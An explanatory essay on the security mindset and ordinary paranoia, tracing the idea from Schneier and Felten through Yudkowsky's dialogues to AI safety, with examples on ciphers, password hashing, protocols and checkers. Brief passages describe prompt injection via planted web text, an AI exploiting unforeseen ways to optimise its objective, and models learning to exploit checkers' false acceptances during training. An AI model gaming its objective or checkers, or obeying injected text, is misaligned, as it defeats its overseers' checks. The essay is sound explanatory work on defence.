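# Security mindset and ordinary paranoia: designing systems that must resist a capable optimiser

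## What is the security mindset, and why is it discussed in AI safety?

The security mindset is the habit of looking at a system and asking how somebody could make it fail. It is a computer security term that the cryptographer and writer Bruce Schneier made widely known in 2008, though he may not have coined it. The wiki entry *Security Mindset* on LessWrong, a forum that hosts much of the discussion about AI, leaves the term's origin open and calls Schneier an outspoken advocate. AI safety researchers have since borrowed the idea for the problem of building a system that stays safe while a capable person or machine searches for cases its designers overlooked.

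### Schneier's essay

*Inside the Twisted Mind of the Security Professional* (Schneier, 2008) opens with an ant farm, a children's toy sold by Uncle Milton Industries. When Schneier and a friend opened the box, they found a card in place of the ants. The buyer wrote an address on the card, and the company mailed the ants there. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by mail. Schneier found it more interesting that the company would send a tube of live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card.

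His other example is SmartWater, a liquid carrying a unique identifier that points to a registered owner. The owner paints it on her valuables so that she can later prove they are hers. When Schneier heard about it, he thought it would be a better idea to paint it on somebody else's valuables and call the police. The scheme assumes that any object carrying her liquid belongs to her, but the liquid doesn't show who applied it.

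In the contrast that later writers quote most, Schneier uses such cases to distinguish good engineering, which means thinking about how things can be made to work, from the security mindset, which means thinking about how they can be made to fail. He blames much bad security on designers who are so busy making things work that they never consider how they could be made to fail, and his examples include voting machines, medical devices and internet protocols. A person with the mindset need not exploit the flaws she finds, but Schneier thinks she would miss most of them without it.

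Schneier doubts that everyone can learn the security mindset. He thinks it is unnatural for most people, including engineers, and guesses that it is far harder to teach than cryptography or safecracking. Yet his essay was prompted by an undergraduate course that tried to teach it. In that course, at the University of Washington, Tadayoshi Kohno had students post security reviews of ordinary things such as traffic lights, smart pill boxes and dorm rooms. Schneier also ends by saying that anyone can exercise the mindset by looking at the world from an attacker's perspective, which is somewhat at odds with his earlier doubt. He supports his views with anecdotes and professional intuition, not measurements. Teachers have still tried to teach the mindset. Carleton College's *Practicing your security mindset* asks students to read the essay and post their own observations to a class channel.

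Schneier republished the piece on his blog, Schneier on Security, as *The Security Mindset*, and linked there to a reply by the computer scientist Ed Felten. In *The Security Mindset and "Harmless Failures"*, on the blog of Princeton's CITP, Felten responded to the objection that the misdirected ants in the story would hurt hardly anyone. He argued that security people dislike even harmless failures because a clever adversary can combine several of them into a harmful one. In an example then in the news, companies that did not want replies to their automatic emails had been using a made-up return address at donotreply.com, a domain they did not own. Somebody registered the domain and began receiving whatever people and mail servers sent back, including bank account details and information about military sites in Iraq. The companies had presumably thought the replies would vanish harmlessly.

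Some of Felten's readers doubted that this mindset was special to security. One argued that good engineers of every kind already think this way, and said that when he checks a system he treats possible failures as deliberate attacks, even when nobody is attacking. That seems a fair correction to Schneier's contrast, which describes engineers who stop once a system works but is less accurate about those who keep checking for failures. It leaves open whether deliberate attacks and bad luck place the same demands on a design.

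### The vocabulary, at a car dealership

One of Kohno's students wrote about collecting her car from a dealership after a service. She gave the attendant her last name and he gave her the car. Most owners would be pleased at how easy that was. Schneier retells the story because a person with the security mindset asks whether anyone who knows a customer's last name can take their car. The dealership example, with invented details added below, is enough to explain most of the field's basic vocabulary.

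An **adversary** is whoever wants the system to fail, such as a car thief at the dealership. The glossary of NIST, the US government's standards institute, defines the term to cover any person, group, organisation or government that does harm or intends to.

A **vulnerability** is a flaw that an adversary can use. At the dealership, the flaw is that the attendant treats knowledge of a surname as proof of ownership. NIST's entry for *vulnerability* collects more than a dozen official definitions, and several include weaknesses that someone may trigger by accident. For example, if two customers called Smith leave their cars on the same day, the attendant may give one of them the other's car, even though neither is trying to steal it.

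An **exploit** is a technique for turning the vulnerability into a breach. CISA's *Explore Terms*, the US cybersecurity agency's glossary, defines it as a way of breaching a system's security in violation of the rules its owner has set. The thief might overhear a customer's name in the queue and come back later to ask for that customer's car, or she might read a name off an envelope on a passenger seat. One vulnerability can support many exploits, and it exists even when nobody uses it.

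Suppose the manager hears of a theft and tells the attendants to ask for the make and colour of the car as well. This is a **patch**. The definitions NIST lists for the term include a "repair job" that is the immediate solution to an identified problem, though not necessarily the best one. The new question stops a thief who knows only a name, but not one who stood in the queue and watched the car arrive. The patch blocks one known failure but leaves in place the design that produced it, because the attendants still hand over keys to anyone who can recite the right facts.

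A **threat model** is an account of who might attack, what they know and can do, and what stands in their way. NIST's entry for *threat modeling* describes it as a form of risk assessment that models both the attack and the defence. The manager's threat model might list strangers who come to the counter and the questions that should catch them. That model would omit an employee who copies keys, so none of the precautions the manager derives from it would address that threat.

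NIST defines a system's **attack surface** as the set of points on its boundary where someone can try to get in, cause an effect or take data out. At the dealership, these points include the counter, the phone line on which a customer can authorise a friend to collect her car, and the yard at night. They also include the appointment book, if people in the queue can read the surnames in it. An online booking page would add another point, however careful the attendants were.

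The dealership may still reasonably decide to change nothing, because an occasional stolen car could cost it less than questioning every customer. Schneier notes that the student's analysis is open to quibbles, and he wonders about the dealer's liability and whether insurance would cover a loss. He regards those as matters of specialist knowledge, and thinks the security mindset consists of noticing the question in the first place.

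### Yudkowsky's two dialogues

Finding attacks and building something that withstands them may be separate abilities. A commenter on Felten's post remarked that hackers are often very good engineers who have strikingly little idea how to design a secure system. Nine years later, Eliezer Yudkowsky based a distinction on much the same observation.

Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's page *Eliezer Yudkowsky* describes him as a founding researcher of AI alignment, the field that aims to get AI systems to pursue what their designers intend, and credits him with helping to popularise the idea that AI might cause human extinction. He gave his account of the security mindset in two fictional conversations, published on consecutive days in November 2017.

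*Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the first, is dated 25 November and appears on MIRI's site. Amber, a philanthropist who would like a more reliable internet, asks Coral, a computer security professional, why security should be a separate subject when programmers already try to stop their software from crashing. Coral's answer leads to Schneier's term "security mindset", which she divides in two. Ordinary paranoia, which plenty of programmers have, is the ability to imagine attacks, including strange and clever ones, and to put a measure in the way of each. The other half, which Amber suggests calling "deep security", guards against mistakes in one's own assumptions. Coral's main illustration of it is a better way for a computer to check passwords. Below both levels she places the "happy innocents", who picture how their system will work and cannot picture how it might fail, even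 when asked.

Yudkowsky added the distinction between ordinary paranoia and the deeper security mindset to Schneier's term. Coral, speaking for Yudkowsky, calls the distinction "my own". When Amber suggests that he has simply stolen Schneier's phrase for a new idea, Coral replies that working security professionals already use the phrase for the deeper half, and that the only unconventional step is to treat ordinary paranoia as a separate stage on the way. Felten's post gives that reply some support, because it advises companies to avoid a harmless-looking failure without waiting to work out whether it is dangerous. Schneier's own examples are nearly all closer to ordinary paranoia, in that somebody has spotted a clever attack. According to the LessWrong entry, the distinction matters because a designer could go on finding and patching flaws forever, whereas a secure system needs a positive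 argument for its security that rests on few assumptions, each very certain.

In the sequel, *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Amber asks how much the mindset matters to people building a wholly new kind of system. She has invested in a company that has raised a hundred million dollars for "merchant drones", which will fly around countries with poor markets, buying and selling goods and using machine learning to decide what prices to pay. She worries that somebody will fool the drones into giving out money. The project's head, Mr Topaz, has told her that of course nobody is going to program them to give money to just anyone. Coral takes this as a sign that he lacks even ordinary paranoia, because he is describing how the drones will behave if everything goes to plan.

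One author wrote both parts in the dialogues, so Amber raises the objections he chose to answer, and Coral only asserts that the deeper skill is rare. The dialogues are best read as a proposal about how to think, to be checked against what has happened to real systems.

### How the idea reaches AI

Most of the first dialogue is about passwords and email, but Yudkowsky had AI in mind throughout. At several points he drops the character of Coral and talks as himself about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI with abilities as broad as a person's. He explains there that he recommends writing down every assumption behind a system's safety because he is trying to do the same for AGI.

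Search connects the two subjects. An optimiser is any process, human or mechanical, that searches many possibilities and selects those that score well on some criterion. The car thief is an optimiser, and she is also an adversary because she succeeds only if the dealership's precautions fail. In AI safety, the optimiser that a design must resist may be a person outside the AI system or the AI itself.

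People attack AI systems, much as they attack other software that handles money or secrets. In the invented case of the merchant drones, a seller who discovers what makes a drone overpay can repeat the trick all day, and the drone's makers may never have thought of it. An AI assistant that reads web pages and email is exposed in the same way, because a stranger can plant text in a page, hoping the assistant will treat it as an instruction. This attack is known as prompt injection. The terms from the dealership example apply directly, since there is an adversary with something to gain and everything the AI reads is part of its attack surface.

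The other case involves no outsider. Suppose the dealership pays its attendant for each car he returns before five o'clock. He soon learns that asking fewer questions raises his pay. He doesn't want to harm the customers or steal anything, but trying to earn more has led him to the same weak point that the thief was looking for. *AI safety mindset*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the corresponding worry that an AI, possibly smarter than its designers, could find "unforeseen clever ways to optimize" whatever it is optimising.

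Arbital's examples include a proposal by the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, who thought that an AI that aimed to compress its sensory data better would do science and make art. Both activities reveal patterns, and data with a known pattern takes less room to store. But an AI could score far higher, without doing any science or art, by building devices that encrypt an endless string of zeros and later reveal the key. The stream looks like noise and hardly compresses at all until the key arrives, when all of it can be compressed to almost nothing.

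The entry describes the two mindsets as similar but not identical, because an AI that turns out as intended is not an adversary. People disagree about whether the mindsets are similar enough to guide how AI is trained, a dispute that began in the comments on that page.

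## Why is it harder to resist a search than to survive chance?

In his first dialogue, Yudkowsky gives a mostly arithmetical reason to doubt that an engineer who prepares properly for bad luck has also prepared for attackers. The reader of Felten's post who treats every possible failure as a deliberate attack implied that the engineer had.

### One kilobyte of input

In the dialogue on MIRI's site, Coral asks Amber to imagine a system that takes in one kilobyte per session. A kilobyte here is 8,000 bits, so there are 2^8000 possible inputs, or about 10^2408, which Coral rounds to 10^2400. She supposes that a googol (10^100) of these inputs make the system do something its designer never intended.

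A googol bad inputs are only one in 10^2308 of the possible inputs. At a billion random inputs per second, the first bad one should arrive after about 10^2299 seconds. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old, so a system that receives only random inputs is in practice as safe as one with no fault.

Someone who understands the system doesn't have to pick inputs at random. She might read the code, notice that the programmer forgot to check the length of a message, and write a bad input the same afternoon. The figure of one in 10^2308 is almost no use for estimating how long she will take.

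Patrice Godefroid, Michael Levin and David Molnar, writing in ACM Queue in 2012, give a much smaller example. A program takes a 32-bit number, adds 3, and crashes if the result is 13. A random input has a 1 in 2^32 chance (about 1 in 4.3 billion) of crashing it, but anyone who reads the code can see that 10 will. At Microsoft, the three had built SAGE, a tool that automates this kind of reading. It runs a program on an ordinary input, records the condition at each branch in the code, and solves for new inputs that would take the other path.

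In April 2007 Microsoft issued an emergency patch for the Windows code that reads animated cursors. An outside researcher had reported the flaw, which extensive fuzzing (feeding a program randomly altered files) had failed to find. SAGE started with an ordinary cursor file, in which it could change 10,072 bytes, and had no information about the file format. It built a file that crashed the code after 7,706 tests, which took 7 hours and 36 minutes on one processor core.

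Amber concludes from the kilobyte example that security is hard because the programmer faces someone who may be more intelligent. Coral calls this almost right, but says the adversary matters less than the "optimization part". SAGE, a testing tool that Microsoft uses to protect its customers, illustrates her point. Its purpose is defensive, but it finds inputs that an attacker would want because it also selects for inputs that take the program somewhere unusual.

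Intelligence also helps an attacker only if some input makes the system misbehave. If none does, Coral says, it makes no difference that the designer has an IQ of 140 and the enemy 160, because security is "not an arm-wrestling contest". A designer can confirm that a tiny program has no such inputs by trying them all. At a billion inputs a second, a computer could try all 2^32 inputs of the program that adds 3 in just over four seconds. Trying every eight-byte input would take nearly 600 years, and trying every kilobyte input is infeasible, so for larger inputs the designer needs an argument that covers all of them at once.

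A bad input can be hard to find as well as rare, a point the dialogue covers only briefly. Ciphers depend on this difficulty. An attacker may know every detail of a good cipher and still have no known way of finding a 256-bit key much faster than by guessing. So a designer who learns of a very rare failure needs to ask whether anything in the system would lead a searcher to it.

### What a clean test record establishes

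Suppose the designer tests the kilobyte system on random inputs and it never fails. Statisticians have a simple rule for such records, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report no complications. After n cases without the event, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n, provided n is more than about 30. This is because, if each independent trial fails with probability p, the chance of no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n, which drops to 5% when p is roughly 3/n. A surgeon with 300 complication-free operations can therefore rule out a complication rate much above 1%, but not a rate of half a percent.

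A year of testing at a billion random inputs a second comes to about 3 × 10^16 trials. If none fails, the failure rate is below about one in 10^16, which would satisfy almost anyone worried about accidents. But one in 10^16 of the possible inputs is still 10^2392 inputs, so a system could pass every test and still have vastly more bad inputs than Coral's googol.

The bound also assumes that future inputs will come from the same source as the tests. That is roughly true of the surgeon's next patient, but not of an input that somebody has chosen because it causes a failure. For such an input, 3/n is not even a loose bound. In Coral's example, we know that the failure rate is exactly one in 10^2308, and the attacker may still get in.

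*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video-processing library, that had been exploitable since 2010. FFmpeg divides each video frame into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each block of the picture belongs to. The number 65,535 means that a block belongs to no slice. Real video uses a handful of slices per frame, so the numbers never get that high. But an attacker can build a frame with 65,536 slices, numbered from zero, so that the last one gets the number reserved for "no slice". The decoder then treats empty space as a neighbouring block and writes outside its memory.

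According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), automated tests had hit the faulty line five million times without catching the problem. If we treat those as independent trials, the rule of three puts the failure rate for files like the test files below one in a million. That estimate was probably correct, but it didn't apply to a file built to trigger the flaw. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, which reads code and guesses where it might break, found the flaw in 2026. The flaw was modest, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be difficult to turn into a working attack.

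Random testing is still useful. Godefroid and his co-authors credit it with finding thousands of security bugs, and say that almost any fuzzing will find something in software that has never been fuzzed. But once the common failures have been removed, further random tests reveal less and less, and they recommend smarter methods for finding the rest.

### Searching for a checker's mistakes

Designers often respond to this problem by adding a checker, such as a test suite or a human reviewer, that accepts or rejects each proposal. Suppose the checker wrongly accepts only one bad proposal in a million. It will almost certainly reject a single bad proposal, but someone who submits ten million independent ones will get ten accepted on average. The probability that at least one is accepted is 1 − (1 − 10^−6)^10,000,000, or about 0.99995. She doesn't need to understand how the checker works, as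 long as she can keep submitting proposals and see which ones pass.

People do this to their own checkers without meaning any harm. A common way to get better answers from a language model is to generate many and keep one that passes a check. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) tested this method on programming problems, using a benchmark's ordinary tests as the checker and a much larger set of hidden tests to see which accepted programs worked. Weaker models produced more programs that passed the ordinary tests but failed the hidden ones. Even with unlimited attempts, some of these models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, the stronger model in the comparison. With a penalty added for each faulty program accepted, the best number of attempts was often below ten.

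Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives an exact formula for this ceiling. Let p be the chance that an attempt is correct, τ the share of correct attempts that the checker accepts, and f the share of wrong attempts that it accepts. Then a = τp is the chance that an attempt is both correct and accepted, and s = a + f(1 − p) is the chance that it is accepted at all. If the system makes N independent attempts and submits one of the accepted answers at random, it is right with probability

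S_N = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, because some attempt eventually passes. The first factor, a/s, is the share of accepted answers that are correct. It doesn't change with N, so it sets a ceiling on the product. Suppose the checker that wrongly accepts one bad proposal in a million also accepts every correct one. If half of all attempts are correct, the ceiling is 99.9999%. If the task is so hard that only one attempt in ten million is correct, the ceiling is about 9%, because the checker accepts about ten wrong answers for every correct one.

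Iyengar also shows that the checker's false acceptances lower the success rate by at most N times f. A short search therefore succeeds almost as often as it would with a perfect checker, so a small pilot can make a checker look much safer than it will be under a long search.

Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, measured a similar effect on mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by how many attempts a model made before the checker had passed at least one solution and rejected at least one, then had human experts regrade a sample of the accepted solutions. The experts judged 28% of these solutions wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. A solution that passes only after many failures deserves more suspicion than one that passes early.

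The ten-million calculation assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, but real checkers' mistakes are not. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight AI judges. A searcher whose proposals are all alike may therefore never find the kind that gets through, but once she finds it, she can use it again and again. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) concludes that when developers use automatic checkers to train a model, wrong acceptances that the model can learn to exploit make training stall or collapse, while random errors mostly slow it down.

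A checker that never accepts a wrong answer has no such ceiling, however long the search. Stroebl and colleagues give the example of software that checks formal proofs, where a wrong rejection only means trying again. Most checkers can't guarantee this, so some designers deliberately make them strict. The system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026), which writes proofs for olympiad problems, accepts a proof only if all 16 of its AI judgments are favourable, because the search can recover from a false rejection but ends at a false acceptance. In an audit, two of the 25 proofs that had passed all 16 were wrong.

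### One design against every attack

Arbital explains the difference in terms of logic by comparing bridges with ciphers. A bridge engineer needs to find a design that stays up, so her task has the form "there is a design that works". A cipher's designer needs one that survives every attack within the opponents' reach, so the task becomes "there is a design such that, for all attacks, it survives". The added "for all" makes it harder both to succeed and to know that one has succeeded. One working attack is enough to break the cipher, so even a long list of failed attacks doesn't prove that it is secure.

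Arbital offers this as a metaphor, and it has limits. A bridge engineer's task also includes a "for all", because the bridge must survive every load and wind it will meet. But she can measure traffic and weather, design for the worst she reasonably expects, and add a margin. Where the wind blows hardest doesn't depend on where the bridge is weakest. I think the difference is that bridge engineers can usually replace "for all" with a range of expected conditions, and cryptographers can't, because attackers choose the conditions.

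The designer's own failure to break a scheme is weak evidence that it is secure, too. Arbital quotes Philip Zimmermann, the author of the encryption program PGP, on a cipher he invented at college in the early 1970s. He believed no intelligence agency could crack it, but years later he found the same scheme in introductory textbooks as a code-breaking homework exercise.

### Satan's computer

Ciphers are complicated, but even a very small design is often hard to defend against every attack. In *Programming Satan's Computer* (1995), Anderson and Needham explained why, using cryptographic protocols, the short exchanges by which computers identify each other and agree on keys. A protocol may consist of only two to five messages, yet researchers kept finding errors in well-known ones years after publication. Anderson and Needham blamed an opponent who controls the network and can alter messages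 at will. They wrote that programming for such a network is like programming a computer that gives subtly and maliciously wrong answers at the worst possible moment.

One of their examples is a fraud against a large British bank. The bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card's magnetic strip so that its cash machines could work while the main computers were busy overnight. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number. A criminal with a card-writing machine changed the account number on his own card to somebody else's, typed his own PIN, and withdrew the other person's money without having to break the encryption. Random damage to a card would hardly ever produce another customer's valid account number and leave everything else intact.

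Needham himself had co-written one of the faulty protocols in 1978. In it, Alice sends Bob her name and a random number, encrypted so that only Bob can read them. Bob replies with her number and one of his own, encrypted for Alice, and she proves who she is by sending his number back. The attack begins when Alice uses the protocol to contact a third person, Charlie. He decrypts her first message, re-encrypts it for Bob, and sends it on. Bob's reply is encrypted for Alice, so Charlie can't read it, but he passes it to her. She decrypts it and sends Bob's number back to Charlie, thinking it is Charlie's, and he uses it to convince Bob that he is Alice.

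This attack went unnoticed for seventeen years, although the protocol has only three messages. The repair was to name the participants explicitly in the messages.

Anderson and Needham contrast Satan's computer with "Murphy's", an ordinary one where things go wrong by accident. Schneier (2001) later set out three levels of difficulty in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*: getting a program to work, to work despite random errors, and to work while an intelligent adversary tries to make it fail. He treats the last as a different kind of programming.

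### Is chance just as devious?

A reader who signed himself Richard would reject Schneier's division. In a comment on Felten's CITP blog post, he argued that anyone who works on concurrent systems, in which many processes run at once, knows that chance is more devious than any human adversary, given a few billion events. He said the correct way to deal with both is the same.

He has a point about concurrent systems. Suppose two cash machines read the same balance at the same instant, and each pays out money that the account can cover only once. If this happens once in a billion transactions, a bank that handles a billion a month should expect it about once a month. Engineers who have dealt with faults like this learn not to dismiss a failure just because it requires a strange coincidence.

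But a few billion events will usually expose only failures that happen at least once in that many. Another reader replied with an example of a much rarer failure. Some file formats mark the beginning and end of an attachment with a random string of 32 bytes, and the program assumes that the string won't also occur inside the attachment. The reader put the odds of an accidental match at one in 2^192, which a programmer can safely ignore. But if the program makes the string from the machine's identifier, the time and a counter, somebody who can learn those values may predict the string and plant it in her own file. That raises the odds of a match to one in a hundred or better, though billions of ordinary attachments would never have revealed the fault.

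Richard was not convinced that resisting an attacker differs from surviving chance. Anderson and Needham would probably have sympathised with his habit of treating failures as attacks, since they hoped that lessons from programming Satan's computer, which an adversary controls, would help people program Murphy's, which fails by chance. I think he is right about the habit but wrong that the two problems are the same. An engineer who faces only chance may stop once a failure is rare enough. If she goes on to remove failures that would never happen by accident, she is already working to the security standard and doing the extra work it requires.

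The value of the extra work depends on whether anything will search the system for those failures. Designers who look only for enemies can easily misjudge this, because the search may come from a customer looking for the lowest price, a programmer trying to pass a test, or an AI choosing among plans.

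## What separates security mindset from ordinary paranoia?

In the dialogue on MIRI's site, Coral's happy innocent never considers what to do about flaws that a search might find in a system. The ordinary paranoid responds by blocking the attacks he can imagine, while a person with deep security tries to redesign the system so that it depends on fewer assumptions.

### A happy innocent's cipher

Coral's example of a cipher designed by a happy innocent is Fast XOR, which amateurs keep reinventing. The inventor picks a password, repeats it until it is as long as the file, and combines the two with XOR, which compares each pair of bits and gives 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Applying the same password again restores the file.

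The step that makes decryption easy also reveals the password, because combining the encrypted file with the original text produces the password. Suppose a letter begins "Dear Sir" and the password is "rainbow". Computers usually store D as 01000100 and r as 01110010, so the first encrypted byte is 00110110. An attacker who guesses that the letter starts with D combines 01000100 with that byte and gets 01110010, which is r. Seven correct guesses give her the whole password, which she can use to decrypt the rest of the letter.

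If someone asks the inventor what could go wrong, Coral expects him to say that the cipher is so strong that a user who loses the password will never get the data back. If pressed, he may suggest that somebody could sabotage his code, or that the computer might spontaneously disobey it. He never thinks about the cipher as someone who wants to read the letter would. Coral thinks the standard advice to show a new cipher to an expert exists partly for people like him.

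An ordinary paranoid looks for flaws and asks the most skilled people he knows to look too. Coral says that he keeps thinking up new tests in the shower, so he does not lack effort.

### Five ways to keep a password file

A computer that checks passwords needs something to check them against. The obvious choice, a file listing every user's name and password, lets anyone who reads it log in as any user.

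An ordinary paranoid therefore guards the file by putting it in a special area of the disk and writing code to control access to it. The system is safe if nobody can read the file except through his code. Coral is uneasy about relying on that assumption. Special code gets less use than ordinary code, so its bugs are more likely to go unnoticed, and there may be a way to read the disk that bypasses it.

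Amber suggests encrypting the file, so that a thief who copies it gets gibberish. But the computer has to decrypt the file to check a password, so it has to keep the key somewhere. Encryption therefore only replaces the assumption that nobody can read the file with the assumption that nobody can read the key.

She then proposes hiding the key in a different place, behind different code, so that a thief must steal two things. This would help a lot if the thefts were independent. If each had a 1 in 100 chance of success, both would succeed in only 1 in 10,000 attempts. But a thief who has read the encrypted file has probably found a way to read the disk directly, and can read the key the same way. If one hole exposes everything, the chance stays at 1 in 100, and hiding seven keys would not change it. The thief may not even need the key, because the computer is built to decrypt the file and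 might be tricked into doing so for the thief.

Coral's solution is to store a **hash** of each password instead of the password itself. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length. A good cryptographic hash function is easy to compute, but nobody knows a practical way to recover the input from the string except by guessing inputs and hashing each guess. At each login, the computer hashes whatever the user types and compares the result with the stored hash. A thief who reads the file can't log in by typing a stored hash, because the computer would hash it again and get a different string.

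Hashing removes the assumption that nobody can read the file. It adds the assumption that the hash function is hard to reverse, and it still depends on users choosing passwords that are hard to guess.

The last step is to add a **salt**, a random string that the computer generates for each account, mixes with the password before hashing, and stores beside the hash. Without salts, two users who both chose "rainbow" would have the same hash, and an attacker could hash a dictionary once and look up every account in it. If she stole a million unsalted hashes, each guess she hashed would test all million accounts, but with a different salt for each account, each hash she computes tests only one. The salt isn't secret, so the designer has nothing more to hide. The designer also no longer has to assume that an attacker will work on each account separately, because the salts force her to.

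Amber concludes that a person with the security mindset finds defences that make the system simpler. Coral says this is almost right, but that the defences simplify the reasoning about the system rather than the system itself. A computer that salts and hashes passwords does more work than one that keeps a plain list, but its designer no longer has to argue that nobody can read the file. Coral would still protect the file, in case the hash function is secretly broken.

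NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* requires systems that follow its guidelines to salt and hash passwords. It also recommends another round of hashing or encryption with a secret key, which the system should store separately, preferably in protected hardware. A thief who steals this key still has to guess passwords one at a time, whereas Amber's hidden key would let the thief read every password at once.

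### Failures that look harmless

Coral also looks for assumptions when something odd happens that does no obvious damage. In Felten's CITP post, companies sent automatic emails with return addresses at donotreply.com, believing that replies went nowhere. An ordinary paranoid might notice that somebody could register the domain, decide that this was unlikely, and turn to a more urgent risk. Coral thinks he has underestimated the probability, but she also says that she has no idea what else might happen to a bounced email and doesn't want to have to study it. She would rather ask whether the system can leave the original message out of a bounce and whether the company can use a return address it controls.

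The history of donotreply.com supports her. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Ain't Nobody's Business But My Own* (2008) retells a Washington Post story by Brian Krebs, who had found the domain's owner, Chet Faliszek. Faliszek bought it in 2000 as a lark. He then received mail meant for Capital One and Merrill Lynch, along with network diagrams and details of vulnerabilities from Yardville National Bank. He posted the best messages on his blog and removed them for anyone who could prove they had donated to an animal charity. He doesn't appear to have registered the domain to attack anyone. So a designer could have been right that no attacker would bother with the domain and still have sent a bank's network diagrams to a stranger. The blog's remedy is to use an address at the company's own domain, which costs almost nothing.

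One of Felten's readers doubted that the companies had thought about failures at all. He suspected they had assumed that nobody would reply to an address that told them not to. If so, the companies lacked even ordinary paranoia.

Coral's other example is OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers put security first. She says they treat any bug that might crash the system as a critical security hole. A crash proves that some part of the code doesn't work as its developers believed, so nobody knows what else it might do.

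OpenBSD's developers say their auditors read the code file by file, looking for ordinary bugs, and fix them without first checking whether anyone could exploit them. A project slide, *Code Audited for Errors*, tells auditors that it isn't worth deciding whether a bug is exploitable. The developers say they have fixed simple, careless errors and discovered only months later that an attacker could have used them. At other times, they say, they fixed one step of a complicated attack before anyone put the steps together.

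AI can now help attackers combine the steps of an attack. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini as saying that Claude Mythos Preview could build an exploit from three, four or sometimes five vulnerabilities that would not achieve very much individually. Felten warned of this danger in 2008.

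Coral is less accurate about how OpenBSD classifies crashes. Core Security's *OpenBSD's IPv6 mbufs Remote Kernel Buffer Overflow* (2007) records a dispute over this. On 21 February 2007, Core sent OpenBSD's developers a program that could remotely crash the kernel, the central part of the operating system. By 26 February, the developers had fixed the current source code and told Core that they no longer used the word "vulnerability" for a bug that only let someone crash a machine remotely. Two days later, they added that it would be surprising if anyone could run their own code through a bug so deep in the system.

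Core did this on 5 March. The developers patched two released versions on 7 March and called the patch a "reliability fix", then changed the label to "security fix" on 9 March. CERT/CC's *OpenBSD IPv6 kernel buffer overflow vulnerability* (2007), a notice from a centre that coordinates such reports, confirmed that a remote attacker might take control of a system as well as crash it.

OpenBSD still uses the milder label, and in March 2026 it issued another "reliability fix" for a remote crash that Claude Mythos Preview had found in 27-year-old code. Plura explains in *OpenBSD 7.9* that the code handled reports of gaps in the data a machine had received, and checked where each gap ended but not where it began. An attacker could choose a starting point that made the kernel write to an invalid address and crash.

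So Coral's rule describes how OpenBSD's developers fix bugs more accurately than it describes how they label them. The 2007 case also shows why the rule can save work. The developers needed at most five days to write a fix, and Core needed another week to find out how dangerous the bug was. A company with thousands of known bugs and few programmers has to decide which to fix first. But if fixing a bug takes less time than working out whether it matters, it makes sense to just fix it.

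### A capital letter and a digit

Many websites once required passwords to contain a capital letter, a digit and a punctuation mark. Coral sees this rule as a precaution against a particular imagined attack, in which somebody guesses "rainbow". A user can satisfy the rule by changing "rainbow" to "rA1nbow!", which is hardly better, but can't use "correct horse battery staple", which is far longer and easier to remember.

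Coral would measure the password's **entropy** instead. If a user picks from 2^b equally likely passwords, the choice has b bits of entropy, and an attacker who knows the method must try up to 2^b possibilities. Four words drawn at random from a list of 2,048 have 4 × 11 = 44 bits. The entropy comes from the random draw. A webcomic made Coral's phrase famous, so anyone who picks it today gets almost none.

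People respond to password character rules in predictable ways. In an example from NIST's *Strength of Passwords*, a user who would have chosen "password" will probably pick "Password1" if the site requires a capital and a number, or "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. *World Password Day* (2026), from the security company Kaspersky, analysed 231 million leaked passwords and found that the vast majority began or ended with a digit. An attacker who knows this can try digits in those positions first.

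The current edition of NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) forbids sites from requiring mixtures of character types or periodic password changes. A password must have at least 15 characters if it alone protects the account, or eight if the user also needs something else to log in, and the site must check it against a list of common and compromised passwords. NIST also recommends letting users see what they type. Coral wants this too, because she thinks hiding the characters discourages long passwords.

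But NIST doesn't adopt Coral's alternative. It says entropy is hard to estimate when people choose their own passwords, so it relies mainly on length, which is simpler. Length is also a surface sign, since the weak password "passwordpassword" has 16 characters. That is one reason for the list of forbidden passwords, which is closer to ordinary paranoia than to anything Coral would call deep. She seems right about the old rules but too optimistic about replacing them, because a website receives only the finished password, which doesn't show how the user came up with it. Its operator can be sure of the entropy only if the site generates the password.

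### Writing down the safety story

When Amber asks how to get from ordinary paranoia to deep security, Coral suggests an exercise but warns that it will probably not work. The designer writes down her safety story, the chain of factual claims that implies the system is safe. She checks that it includes every empirical assumption, then asks herself whether she believes each one.

The claims have to be neutral, which is difficult. Amber's first attempt, "The login system works to keep out attackers", only restates what she wants. Her second is "the password is too hard to guess", but "too hard" also depends on her wishes. Her third, that the password has enough entropy that an attacker can't make enough guesses, has the same problem with the word "enough". Coral finally supplies two neutral claims, that every password has at least 50 bits of entropy and that no attacker can make more than a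 trillion guesses in total.

"Can" still hides a hope, so Coral breaks the claim about guesses into three facts. The system rejects attempts less than a second apart, the attacker keeps going for less than a month, and she opens fewer than 300,000 connections at once. If the one-second limit applies to each connection, then in a 30-day month she can make at most

300,000 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 7.8 × 10^11 guesses,

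which is below a trillion. Fifty bits of entropy means 2^50, or about 1.13 × 10^15, possible passwords. Her chance of finding a given one is therefore

(7.8 × 10^11) / (1.13 × 10^15) ≈ 0.0007,

or less than 0.1%. "Too hard to guess" has become four claims that somebody could check.

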